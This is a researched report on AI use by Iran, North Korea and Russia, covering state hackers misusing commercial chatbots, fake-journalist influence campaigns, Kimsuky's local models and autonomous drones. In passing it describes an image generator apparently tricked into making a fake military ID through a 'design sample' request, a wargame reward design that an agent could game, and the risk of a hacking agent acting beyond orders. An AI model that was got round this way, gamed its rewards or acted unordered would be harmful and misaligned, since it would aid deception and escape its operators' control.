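Iran adopted a national AI strategy in 2024 and announced a national AI organisation. In 2025 it began developing a national AI platform that should keep working if the country is cut off from the global internet. Sharif University in Tehran, which is under Western sanctions for its military links, is building the platform, according to the Croatian news site tportal's summary of a Financial Times investigation published after three months of war.

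An offline platform makes sense for Iran because its government has repeatedly shut down the internet during protests, and an American company can close an Iranian user's account at any time. Alex Leslie of the security company Recorded Future describes Iran's investment in AI as a programme to modernise its national security. He thinks the government also hopes AI will soften the effects of sanctions and war.

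Iran has too little computing power to train a frontier model, and sanctions make it hard to buy more, since the United States bars almost all technology exports to the country. Running a finished model needs much less computing power. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on a portable disk and can run on two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An engineer in Tehran who has downloaded the weights needs no further help from abroad. Analysts told the Financial Times that much of Iran's AI infrastructure uses open-source models and local systems, in closed networks that foreigners can't monitor.

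In early April, Israeli and American strikes badly damaged AI laboratories at Sharif and the data centre that houses the platform's key infrastructure. No public figure exists for the computing power Iran lost. The strikes probably did more harm to its ability to train models and serve many users than to its ability to use existing models, because a copy of the weights may survive on a disk elsewhere. Sanctions make chips harder to replace, though Gil Messing of the Israeli security company Check Point expects Iran to pay whatever it must for the best technology it can get.

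### Three hundred military papers

The Financial Times also analysed about 300 papers that Iranian military journals had published over the previous five years. According to tportal, their authors study how AI could help with:

- electromagnetic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radio and radar signals
- faster decisions in command centres
- drone navigation
- underwater targeting

Nicole Grajewski, who studies Iran's armed forces at Sciences Po in Paris, concludes that Iran wants to keep up with the most technologically advanced militaries. About 60 papers a year show a steady interest, but turning research into a working weapon takes much more work.

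A researcher might train drone navigation software on aerial photographs and report that it finds a drone's position in 95 of 100 tests. Engineers would then have to make it run on a computer light enough for the drone to carry, and test it at night, in smoke and over landscapes missing from the photographs. The army would need enough chips for hundreds of drones, and crews who know when to distrust the software. The project could fail at any of these points, and no journal would have to report the failure. Researchers may also publish mainly to get promoted. But the armed forces would probably keep their most useful results secret, so published papers could also understate what Iran can do.

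The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from Iran's regular army, says it has cruise missiles that use AI for navigation, guidance and resistance to jamming. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy thinks the Guards are probably able to use such technology, but says it is unclear whether they have used it successfully in combat.

There is some indirect evidence that Iran used AI to plan attacks. Grajewski notes that Iran chose its targets in the Persian Gulf consistently during the first attacks, which suggests to her that software may have helped with analysis and planning. She also thinks Iran probably used AI to locate American forces. However, officers' prewar target lists could explain the consistency just as well.

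American use of AI in the same war is better documented, as are its risks. US forces have used Palantir's Maven Smart System and Anthropic's Claude to analyse intelligence and suggest targets. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* cites a September CNN report that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of false AI-assisted intelligence that it was carrying nuclear components.

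### APT42 and Gemini

Iran's hackers leave traces on American companies' servers, so their use of AI is easier to document than that of its missile engineers. The best-documented group is APT42, which Google attributes to the Iranian government. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that in late 2025 APT42 used Google's model Gemini to research organisations and individuals, invent people whom a particular target might trust, translate messages, and help write and correct malicious software.

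Language help matters a great deal for this kind of spying, because a hacker in Tehran who poses as a recruiter at an American defence company may have to write convincingly to the target for weeks. One analyst quoted in the Financial Times said it was difficult to pass for a Californian for a month. Nadimi says Google Translate had already helped Iran's security agencies, which have few experts in English and Russian, to study Western military research faster.

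Google closed the accounts involved but did not say how many accounts or victims there were. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had not yet seen any government's hackers or propagandists gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. The measurable gain was in productivity, but Google gave no figure for it.

In September, Google said that APT42 was also using models to develop attack infrastructure and study how software is protected, according to ynet, which says the group apparently belongs to the Revolutionary Guards. In November, Google reported that APT42 was still using AI to gather intelligence and deceive people, ynet says. The headlines on the November report were about attacks that AI agents had carried out almost without human help, but the account of APT42 mentions no such attacks.

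Google's figures, reported by tportal, also show Iranian hackers using its AI tools much more intensively than the more sophisticated hackers of Russia, China and North Korea. The Iranians asked, among other things, how to disrupt American F-35 fighter jets. The difference may reflect who uses Google's tools more than it reflects Iran's ambitions, since Chinese hackers have good models at home.

Other companies have found Iranian users too. Anthropic's September report describes Iranian use of Claude in work against the US Navy and individual Israelis, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran used Claude to target US Navy, Israeli individuals*. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it regularly blocks people linked to Iran and that models with safeguards give them no new hacking abilities. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but Google's findings up to February suggest the same.

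### Half a million attacks or half a billion

The United Arab Emirates, which Iran attacked with thousands of missiles and drones, has published a figure for the cyberattacks it faces, but news outlets report it differently. The news site tportal gives more than half a million attacks a day, while the Indian newspaper Mint gives more than half a billion. Both were summarising the same Financial Times article, so one of them probably made a mistake.

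Half a million attacks a day is about six a second, and half a billion is about 5,800 a second. The smaller figure is safer to use, but neither is much evidence of AI's effect. Governments that publish such totals often count every automated probe of a network, and most probes achieve nothing. The Emirates said that attackers had used ChatGPT in some of the operations, but did not say how many attacks came from Iran or how many would have failed without AI.

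### Seven journalists who did not exist

On 8 October, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes an Iranian influence operation it calls Bogus Bylines. The operators invented seven Western journalists and offered articles under their names to real publications. OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles published in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, with more appearing after the war began.

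According to Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*, the operators gave ChatGPT English drafts of the articles and had it edit them to suit a particular publication. Several news reports nevertheless called the articles AI-generated. The operators then asked ChatGPT for an email to the editor. It also wrote a biography for one of the journalists, and social media comments that presented the United States as the aggressor and Iran as defiant.

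Nearly 100 articles in 15 months is six or seven a month, or about one for each invented journalist. Two or three people could write that much without AI. AI probably helped the operators more by writing fluent English and meeting each outlet's requirements than by increasing the number of articles.

Their success also depended on editors trusting familiar channels. The Port St. Joe Star, a local paper in Florida, received one article through PeaceVoice, which had supplied it with articles for years. The publisher told The Washington Post that he therefore hadn't checked who the writer was, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*. Some outlets have since removed articles, and PeaceVoice has tightened its rules on AI.

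An earlier Iranian operation, Storm-2035, relied on its own websites. Engadget's *OpenAI shut down an Iranian influence op that used ChatGPT* describes what OpenAI found in August 2024, when it first banned the operators' accounts. The impact ratings below use a scale of one to six.

| | Storm-2035 (August 2024) | Bogus Bylines (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's task | Writing articles and posts | Editing articles, writing to editors, writing comments |
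| Where the articles appeared | Five websites posing as news outlets | About a dozen real outlets |
| Response | Most posts got few or no likes, shares or comments | Editors published the articles; the comments got little attention |
| OpenAI's impact rating | 2 | 4 |
| Who was behind it | Microsoft linked it to the Iranian government | Unknown; possibly a company working for hire |

OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that Storm-2035's operators returned to ChatGPT after the ban, this time to generate batches of short comments in English and Spanish, which accounts posing as local residents posted on X.

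The rise from 2 to 4 reflects where the articles appeared and does not measure whether they changed anyone's mind. One outlet that published them had nearly two million Facebook followers, but most followers never see a given article. CNN found that none of the publications it identified was a major mainstream news organisation. The operators' own reports are no better a measure, since OpenAI said the operators used dubious or deceitful methods to exaggerate their success.

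The evidence linking the fake journalists to Iran's government is weaker than many headlines imply. The Jerusalem Post's headline attributed them to Iran. OpenAI had traced the accounts to Iran, and the operators wrote their instructions in Persian, but the company could not establish who they were or whether they worked for the government. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI thought the activity looked like that of a commercial firm hired to influence opinion. The government is a plausible customer, given the articles' content, but nobody has published evidence that it paid.

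Iranian state accounts also openly post AI-generated propaganda videos that mock President Trump, some of which have gone viral. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Iranian, Russian, Chinese and Saudi propagandists were using AI for satire and political material, but had not achieved a breakthrough in any of these countries.

### Supermarkets, water systems and ships

The most serious attacks of 2026 caused physical damage. On 11 and 12 October, hackers tampered with refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France. The attack caused fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food worth tens of millions of euros, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). On 9 November, France attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit in the cyber command of the Revolutionary Guards.

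Recorded Future tracks a group that it calls GreenJuliett and others call CyberAv3ngers, which probably belongs to this unit. In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts linked to the group after the hackers used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and draft scripts. Two years later, Recorded Future found that servers the group probably uses held chat programs made for Persian speakers and software that gives users access to several AI models. Some of the group's servers had also communicated with servers that host Claude.

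This is decent evidence that the hackers now have AI available in their daily work, but much weaker evidence of what they do with it. They could be using Claude to plan sabotage or to translate manuals, and Recorded Future stresses that it has not confirmed any particular misuse. *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Recorded Future's researchers think the group or an affiliate was probably behind two recent waves of attacks in Europe. But they have not independently linked the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks or determined whether AI was used in them.

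An Israeli specialist who responds to such incidents told NPR that AI seemed to have helped Iranian hackers understand refrigeration equipment quickly. An experiment by the security company Claroty makes this plausible. Its staff used AI to repeat six months of research on the brand of equipment hit in France, which took 28 minutes and cost about $6. But the team already knew the findings, so it could recognise a right answer. Attackers without that knowledge would waste time on wrong ones. Claroty also sells protection for industrial systems, so it benefits when customers worry about attacks.

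Even Claroty's Sean Tufts thinks geopolitics has done more than AI to increase attacks on industry. He told Sabin that the Iranians have "taken the gloves off". The other incidents of 2026 fit that explanation. In the summer, suspected Iranian hackers attacked water treatment systems in the United States and refrigerators in shops on American military bases. In November, American officials were investigating possible Iranian links to attacks on as many as 50 commercial ships. No one has published proof that AI was necessary in any of these cases.

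As of early December, Recorded Future had seen ready-to-use servers associated with the group, but no new targets. It could not say whether another attack was coming.

### Foreign control and loss of control

Iran's leaders have described AI as dangerous, but their warnings concern dependence on other countries rather than the loss of human control that some Western researchers fear. In August 2024, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei told the new cabinet that merely using AI was no advantage, because other countries controlled its deeper layers. He warned that powerful states might create an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Iran would then have to ask permission to use it.

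Many Western researchers want an agency like the one Khamenei described, so that inspectors could check whether a company or country is building dangerous models. He expected it to keep weaker states weak. His suspicion is easy to understand given Iran's long dispute over nuclear inspections, and Iran would probably be just as suspicious of any proposal to monitor data centres. The offline platform directly addresses his worry. It also gives the state more influence over what a chatbot tells Iranians, which would help a government that fears foreign ideas.

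In 2023, the Financial Times reported that clerics in the holy city of Qom wanted AI to help them search religious texts and issue rulings faster, but did not want it to replace senior clerics. Their concern, which sounds closer to Western concerns about AI, was about who has the authority to rule on religious questions. A program that drafts rulings can threaten that authority even when it works exactly as instructed.

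None of these concerns involves an AI system that resists its operators. A platform that works without the internet protects Iran from a foreign company cutting off access, but the model on it could still misbehave.

Some Iranian researchers may still worry about loss of control. The 300 papers came from military journals, where one would expect articles about uses of AI. Such worries are more likely to appear in Persian journals of computer science, philosophy and law, or in seminary publications, which foreign journalists rarely cover.

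Iran could have an AI agent act against its wishes long before it can train a frontier model. According to IntelFusions, GreenJuliett uses AI as an assistant, and people still carry out the attacks. But agents that break into computer systems largely by themselves are now free to download. Recorded Future counted 2,978 servers running one of these agents on 19 November, twice as many as a month earlier, and did not tie them to Iran. If the Revolutionary Guards gave such an agent access to industrial equipment, it could cause damage that nobody in Tehran had ordered.

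## North Korea: AI for theft, drones and missiles

North Korea has too few advanced chips and too little electricity to train a frontier model. Its hackers and overseas workers use foreign AI to steal secrets and earn money, and its leader, Kim Jong Un, has called AI a top priority for his weapons. There is good evidence that the hackers use AI, but almost no evidence that North Korea's weapons use it.

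### Small models on old chips

The political scientist Kim Sang-bae writes in *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that North Korea reportedly makes do with older server processors, consumer graphics cards and mobile chips. It uses them to analyse reconnaissance images, track targets and control unmanned vehicles.

Many useful tasks can run on consumer chips. A program that spots tanks in aerial photographs can have a few million parameters and run on a phone chip. A language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary gaming card, which draws less power than an electric kettle. Such a model would write mediocre code, but it could translate a stolen letter or correct the English in a fraudulent email.

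Developers can also avoid most of the cost of training by starting from someone else's model, a method called transfer learning. Suppose a foreign laboratory has trained a model to recognise cars and buildings from the air. The model already picks out edges, shapes and shadows, so an engineer in Pyongyang might need only a few thousand pictures of South Korean howitzers to teach it to recognise those too. Ri Jonghyok of Kim Il Sung University published a paper on transfer learning in 2023. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), published by 38 North, the Stimson Center's website on North Korea, warns that sanctions and export controls mainly stop physical goods, while a trained model can be emailed across a border.

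North Korea's government founded an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and many universities have added AI programmes since 2018. Companies advertise phones that recognise faces and security cameras that use neural networks. In a 2022 study, nuclear scientists used a genetic algorithm to arrange fuel in a reactor. Their program, which does not require a modern AI chip, tries many arrangements, then combines and alters the best ones to get better ones.

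North Korea publishes little AI research internationally. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counted 161 papers from 2017 to 2023 that might involve AI, which ranked the country 145th out of 160 countries. China published about 860,000. The count is a poor measure of North Korea's ability because it leaves out domestic journals that often carry AI research and includes some papers that only use common statistical methods.

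About 70 of the 161 papers had Chinese co-authors, although a 2016 UN resolution restricts scientific cooperation with North Korea. 38 North found no sign that the joint work had direct military uses. Chinese universities could still teach North Korean researchers skills they later use for weapons.

### Workers who hide behind a chatbot

North Korean programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and earn foreign currency for the state. A worker can use a chatbot to write the CV of an invented American, suggest answers during the interview, do the programming and write to colleagues. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that workers linked to North Korea were using commercial AI to disguise their identities, write code and complete technical assignments.

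Anthropic reported that some North Korean workers seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without Claude. If so, the state no longer has to train each worker for years. But Anthropic had to judge their skill from their requests to Claude, and a competent programmer in a hurry might make the same ones.

UN sanctions monitors estimated in March 2024 that these workers earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. The monitors relied on information from member governments, which outsiders cannot check. The estimate covers all the workers' pay, whether or not they used AI. A chatbot may double what a worker sends home if it lets him hold two jobs instead of one, but the state gains nothing if it only saves him time.

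Cryptocurrency theft brings in far more per operation. Kim Sang-bae cites the hack of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, as proof of North Korea's power in cyberspace. The United States has moved to seize $1.2 billion linked to that hack. Kim offers no evidence that the hackers needed AI, but he gives a better example from an October 2026 Microsoft report. He says Microsoft found that two groups linked to North Korea, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, had used Artex, a freely available framework for AI security agents, in their attacks.

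### What Genians found on Kimsuky's servers

In August 2026, the South Korean security company Genians published the most detailed account of North Korean hackers' use of AI. The company had spent months studying logs from servers used by Kimsuky, a hacking group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence agency. The hackers used these servers to control infected computers, develop malware, manage stolen data and learn about AI.

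The logs contained traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running language models on one's own computer. Some news reports, including The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools*, wrongly described these programs as models. Genians lists models that Ollama can run, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, but does not say which ones the hackers used.

| Trace in the logs | What it shows | What it leaves open |
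|---|---|---|
| Key files that Ollama creates when it first starts | Someone ran the program | Which model they ran, and for what |
| A database created by GPT4All's document search | Someone set up the search | Whether the documents were stolen |
| Speech recognition software and a Korean guide to it | Someone wanted to turn recordings into text | Whether they had stolen any recordings |
| Software components for building AI agents | The hackers probably meant to put AI into their own programs | Whether they finished any |
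| No large training datasets or newly trained models | The hackers were using other people's models | Whether anyone trained models elsewhere |

The document search may be the most useful of these to a spy. Hackers who had stolen 20,000 emails from a foreign ministry could ask who is travelling to Washington in May. The search would find the most relevant passages and give them to the model, which would write an answer. The hackers would not have to read every email, and the emails would stay on their computer.

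Genians concludes that the group was still learning how to build existing AI into its attacks, which fits the Korean blog posts and beginners' guides the hackers had saved. The company also suggests, without enough evidence, that they were preparing to search stolen documents automatically. They may well have been, but a database file does not show what they put in it.

The findings also rest on one company, which sells security software and promotes it in the same report. In *The Offline Turn*, the blogger cyberwarrior76 (2026) considers the evidence credible but uncorroborated, which seems right. Genians has better evidence that the hackers were North Korean, because they used northern spellings of common words and kept them even when they deleted and retyped a phrase.

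### Why banning accounts does not help

When the hackers run a model on their own machines, its developer cannot see their questions and has no account to close. Rules such as DeepSeek's can therefore help only before the weights are published.

Kimsuky still uses American services, though. Genians saw one of the hackers write a question in Korean about how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus program, translate it with Google and paste it into ChatGPT. The group also used Cursor, a commercial AI programming tool. Presumably these services are better or more convenient than the models the hackers can run themselves, in which case a ban still hinders them somewhat.

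The group also uses AI to make bait for its attacks. Two English-language bait documents were created almost two weeks apart in March 2026, both within a minute after 5 a.m., which suggests that a program produced them on a schedule. In an earlier attack, hackers believed to belong to Kimsuky sent a defence agency an email containing a fake military identity card and hidden malware. The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* reports that they got an image generator to make the card by asking for a "design sample". A locally run image model might not have refused a direct request.

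### Kim Jong Un's drones

Kim Jong Un has asked for AI weapons several times since 2024. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, lists his main orders. Kim Sang-bae is the source for the February 2026 party congress. The table compares what North Korea has announced with what outsiders could see.

| Date | Announcement | Outside evidence |
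|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Mass production of suicide drones | Photographs show drones, but not how many North Korea makes |
| March 2025 | Test of suicide drones with AI | Still photographs of drones and explosions |
| September 2025 | AI is a top priority, and drone production must grow | Satellite images show new hangars and factory buildings |
| February 2026 | The party congress makes AI drones a major priority | A satellite image shows two large drones outdoors, possibly prototypes |
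| October 2026 | Exhibition of drones, with a call for "absolute superiority" | Photographs of over 30 types; South Korea detects about ten projectiles |

Every claim in this table that a weapon uses AI comes from North Korean state media. Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft* could only relay what the state news agency had said about the March 2025 tests. Outsiders have confirmed that North Korea has drones, that some of them fly and that it is building more production sites for them.

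38 North's *Current Status of North Korea’s Drone Program* (2025) found no significant demonstration of what the drones can do. State television had shown the two largest models in flight, the Saetbyol-4 and the Saetbyol-9, which resemble the American Global Hawk and Reaper. Nothing was known about their guidance, and the windows in their noses might have had no sensors behind them. State media had shown the smaller drones only in still photographs, and at least one of their target vehicles was partly made of wood.

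A drone described as using AI could work in several ways. It might fly to coordinates entered before take-off, which would hardly count as AI. It might keep following a tank that an operator has picked out on a screen, even after jamming cuts the radio link. Or it might search an area and choose a target by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon. A photograph of the explosion could look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to see the target move, know when the operator lost contact, and have some record of what the software did.

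The October exhibition near Wonsan offered little proof of what North Korea's drones can do. Its most striking exhibit was a large tailless drone shaped like a stealth bomber. Spider's Web's *Korea Północna pokazała swoje drony. Niszczą makiety sprzętu polskiej armii* (2026) cites experts at the magazine The War Zone, who said there was no confirmation that it could fly. Some of the 30 types on display had appeared before, and North Korea published no technical data or timetable for adding AI.

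Kim Sang-bae writes that the October demonstrations involved small AI models built into drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles. Reuters reports only that the weapons took part in a firepower display and that Kim Jong Un said AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority, so North Korea may not have such weapons yet. His sister, Kim Yo-jong, also boasted of AI and of missiles that manoeuvre at low altitude, but low flight isn't evidence of AI because cruise missiles could do it long before modern AI.

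Some of the small drones appeared to trail an optical fibre, which lets an operator steer without a radio signal. If North Korea can make these drones in large numbers, its army can avoid jamming without using AI. The fibre limits a drone's range, but the technology has been proven in Ukraine.

The programme is still a serious one. 38 North notes that North Korea has a record of improving weapons that looked crude at first. *Additional Small Kamikaze Drone Launch Pads Installed for Large-Scale Demonstration* (2026), by the satellite imagery company SI Analytics, reports preparations for a large demonstration at Panghyon, the main drone base. The company forecasts mass production of small attack drones.

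### What came from Russia

North Korea has worked on military drones since at least 2011, when it reportedly bought American-made target drones through a Middle Eastern country. It unveiled its Saetbyol drones in 2023, before it sent troops to Russia, so Russia did not start the programme.

Russia's clearest contribution is combat experience. According to South Korean intelligence, North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to Russia since October 2024. The first troops suffered massive losses in the Kursk region, but Ukrainian soldiers who fought them told reporters that the North Koreans had learned quickly. One captain, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), said they went from "World War II tactics to managing on the battlefield with drones". They now move in small, scattered groups that are harder for drones to hit, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2026). The Ukrainian soldiers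 had no obvious reason to praise their enemy, which makes their account more believable, but they saw only one part of the front.

According to Kim Sang-bae, a group of governments that monitors the sanctions concluded in May 2025 that Russia had also supplied North Korea with short-range air defences and electronic warfare equipment since November 2024. Jammers help drone development because engineers can test their own drones against them. RUSI, a British defence institute, describes newer computer-controlled machine tools in North Korean arms factories after Russia and North Korea's 2024 defence deal. Such tools help to make missile and drone parts accurately and in quantity.

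It is less certain that Russia has taught North Korea to mass-produce long-range drones. Two American institutes only raised the possibility that North Koreans could learn this at Russia's Yelabuga factory. No published evidence shows that Russia handed over AI software for weapons. Russian officers could have shown North Koreans how such software performs in battle, and recordings of real attacks would be good training material. North Korea could have collected some of these recordings itself.

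Russia had good reason to reward North Korea for its ammunition shipments. ISDP (2026), a Swedish institute, cites shipping analysis that points to about 16,000 containers, holding 4 to 6 million shells. The evidence so far suggests that what North Korea got in return has done more to teach its soldiers to fight with drones than to make the drones intelligent.

### Does anyone in Pyongyang worry about AI?

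News reports of Kim Jong Un's remarks on military AI describe his priorities and his wish for more production. They quote no warning about accidents, escalation or machines that ignore orders, but his remarks at a weapons display reveal little about what his engineers discuss among themselves.

It is unclear whether North Korean researchers write about loss of control over AI. 38 North used about 800 technical terms to compile its count of 161 papers and left out domestic journals, so it would have missed an essay on the dangers of AI in a Pyongyang philosophy journal.

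A military study published by two North Korean authors in 2022 raises a problem that safety researchers would recognise. It describes a wargame in which a software agent learns by trial and error, earning rewards for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy and for surviving longer. An agent that fires two shells, hits with both and then hides gets a perfect score for accuracy and a good one for survival, even if it does nothing to win. The designers have to give victory enough weight to prevent this. 38 North does not report how they did so, and they may have seen it as only a programming problem. But an army that trained a real weapon this way would have a practical reason to care whether the weapon pursued the goal its officers intended.

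Attendance at international meetings would be weak evidence of whether North Korean scientists worry about AI risks. UN restrictions on scientific cooperation give organisers a reason not to invite them, and 38 North urges conference hosts to warn scholars about the risks of working with them. A North Korean expert who worried about runaway AI would have trouble joining the scientists' dialogues that Chinese researchers attend. The country's UN votes on AI show its diplomatic position but little about what its scientists think.

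### Can limited AI weaken deterrence?

Kim Sang-bae argues that South Korea has relied on the outdated assumption that North Korea has nuclear weapons but no AI, so the South can use its better technology to deter a nuclear attack. The North can now do disproportionate damage with modest AI, in cyberattacks and with cheap drones. He also fears that Pyongyang might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, if South Korea's AI seemed to threaten the survival of the North's nuclear arsenal.

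His claim about disproportionate damage is plausible for hacking. A spy with a small language model can sort stolen documents faster, and a worker with a chatbot can keep a job he might otherwise lose. But North Korea was very good at stealing money before these tools existed, so AI has mostly improved an old threat. Stolen cryptocurrency can help pay for weapons, but it is hard to see how it stops South Korea and the United States from retaliating against a nuclear attack.

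The October exhibition gives some support to his claim about drones, because the mock targets included radar vehicles. If cheap drones destroyed enough radars, South Korea would have less warning of incoming missiles and more trouble shooting them down. However, a drone first has to get near the right radar. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, judges that North Korea probably lacks the targeting infrastructure for this kind of precise attack, though Russian expertise could help it build one. Software on the drone can recognise a radar vehicle in front of its camera but can't work out where in South Korea the radars are. Limited AI would be more useful near the border, where distances are short.

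The fear of a first strike is the most convincing part of Kim Sang-bae's argument. If South Korean software could find mobile missile launchers by comparing thousands of satellite images, Kim Jong Un might think he could lose his missiles in the first hours of a war, and he would have a stronger motive to use them early. That danger would exist even if North Korea had no AI of its own. Kim Sang-bae cites no North Korean order or doctrine that shows such a change, so for now this is a reasoned worry about how Pyongyang might react. He recommends closer defence cooperation among South Korea, the United States and Japan, which would help against drones and hackers. It would do less to reduce the fear of losing the missiles, and might increase it if the three countries also got better at finding them.

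## Russia: AI in the war in Ukraine and rules of its own

Russia uses AI in its war in Ukraine mainly to help drones hit targets after Ukrainian forces have jammed their radio link. In a few cases, software also appears to have chosen the target. Russia has shared its battlefield experience with North Korea. President Vladimir Putin has called for limits on what AI may do without a human, but he worries at least as much about foreign models shaping what Russians think.

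### Sber and Yandex

Russia's leading developers of large language models are Sber, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine. On 26 November 2026 Sber released GigaChat 4, an open-weight model that can work on its own as an agent for several hours. Sber ranks it among the world's best open-weight models but acknowledges that leading foreign models could already do such work, according to Business News This Week's *Sber unveils GigaChat 4, model capable of operating autonomously*.

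Sber's claims about its previous model give a rough idea of how far the company trails the American frontier. In July, Sber (2026) announced that GigaChat 3.5 Ultra had come close to DeepSeek 3.2 on several measures, which Sber had chosen itself. DeepSeek had released 3.2 seven months earlier, and CAISI put DeepSeek's next flagship about eight months behind the American frontier. If DeepSeek 3.2 trailed by about as much, Sber was about fifteen months behind in July.

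Yandex followed in September with Alice AI Foundation, which has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them at a time. *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (2026) reports the company's own scores, including 50.5 points on a programming test, against 50.4 for a small Qwen model and 38.1 for a DeepSeek one. Both rivals are raw models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants, and neither is at the frontier. Yandex also wrote two of the Russian-language tests on which its model did well.

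Sber and Yandex dispute whose models are truly Russian. In July, Sber's president, Herman Gref, claimed that Yandex had merely retrained Alibaba's Qwen, which Yandex denied. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026) explains that an official status is at stake. An AI law in force since 1 September, No. 243-FZ, distinguishes "sovereign" models, built entirely from Russian components, from "national" ones, which may contain foreign parts. The government will decide which models qualify, but is still drafting the procedure.

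Sanctions limit what either company can build. Russia's AI strategy acknowledges the country's poor access to advanced computing, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. The strategy aims to raise computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Reaching the target would take about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips if it refers to the low-precision arithmetic used to train AI, or about 15,000 if it refers to the high-precision arithmetic used in science. Either would be a small cluster by the standards of American laboratories.

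Many skilled people have also left. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, though that figure covers programmers of every kind. Russia is training replacements. More than 20,000 students will attend Yandex's programmes with partner universities this academic year, a third more than last year, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ* (2026). These students will take years to match experienced researchers, and some may leave too.

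### Why jamming favours machine vision

A drone pilot normally steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers drown out the radio signal, often in the last few hundred metres of the flight, because armies put them near what they want to protect. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link 500 metres from a truck, it needs another 18 seconds to get there. In that time a truck doing 40 kilometres an hour will have moved 200 metres, so a drone that keeps flying straight will miss.

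With machine vision, the pilot marks a target, such as a truck, on the screen while the radio link still works. A small computer on the drone then finds the target in each new image and corrects the course. Jamming can no longer stop the drone because it needs no signal. Optical fibre, which some North Korean drones appear to use, also avoids jamming but adds weight.

The homing software can be very simple. Bondar reports that it is standard on every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood. The software follows a patch of the image that moves or stands out, and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300, while the better-known Lancet costs around $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 twin-engined Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

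### What recovered drones show

Weapons makers have reason to exaggerate what their products can do. Ukrainian intelligence has better evidence because it can take captured drones apart, but it also has an interest in showing that Western chips end up in Russian weapons. The table lists both sides' claims separately from the evidence.

| Weapon | Claim | Evidence | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
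| Tyuvik | Developers: it strikes by itself once an operator has set the target | Developers' announcements of tests and serial production | Operator |
| Lancet | Maker: better target recognition, and a hit on a fast Ukrainian sea drone | Ukrainian specialists think the footage shows a human steering | Operator, with software refining the final approach |
| Orion and Grom | Maker: one Grom could direct a swarm of ten small drones | No confirmed use of swarms; captured Orions lacked the computers for it | Operator |
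| Geran-2 | Ukrainian side: AI probably recognises targets | An Nvidia computer in the wreckage, and video equipment that could also serve a human operator | Unclear |
| V2U | Ukrainian intelligence: it searches for and selects targets itself | An Nvidia computer, and no radio link in those captured in late 2025 | Probably software |

The Tyuvik entry comes from the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The Geran-2 entry comes from *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Most of the rest comes from Bondar.

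The drone makers' record is a reason to treat Russian announcements with caution. Kronshtadt, which builds the Orion, had promoted swarms since 2021, but by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. The evidence of AI in use is stronger for ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet. A Lancet operator described switching on a feature he called "Ira" for the last part of an attack. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA sells for civilian drones that inspect pipelines and look for fires.

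The V2U, an autonomous loitering munition, is the most important case. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that operators could fly early V2Us manually over Ukraine's mobile phone network. In jammed areas, the drones apparently navigated by comparing the view below with stored pictures of the terrain. V2Us captured in October and November 2025 had no modem, so nobody could have steered them after launch.

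A drone without a radio may be flying to coordinates entered beforehand, so the missing radio does not prove that software picks the target. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says the hardware could find and attack targets if its models were well trained, but that the truth is probably more complicated than the Ukrainian claim. Bondar also relies on how the drones behaved in flight, including what looked like independent choice of targets, and concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

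### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

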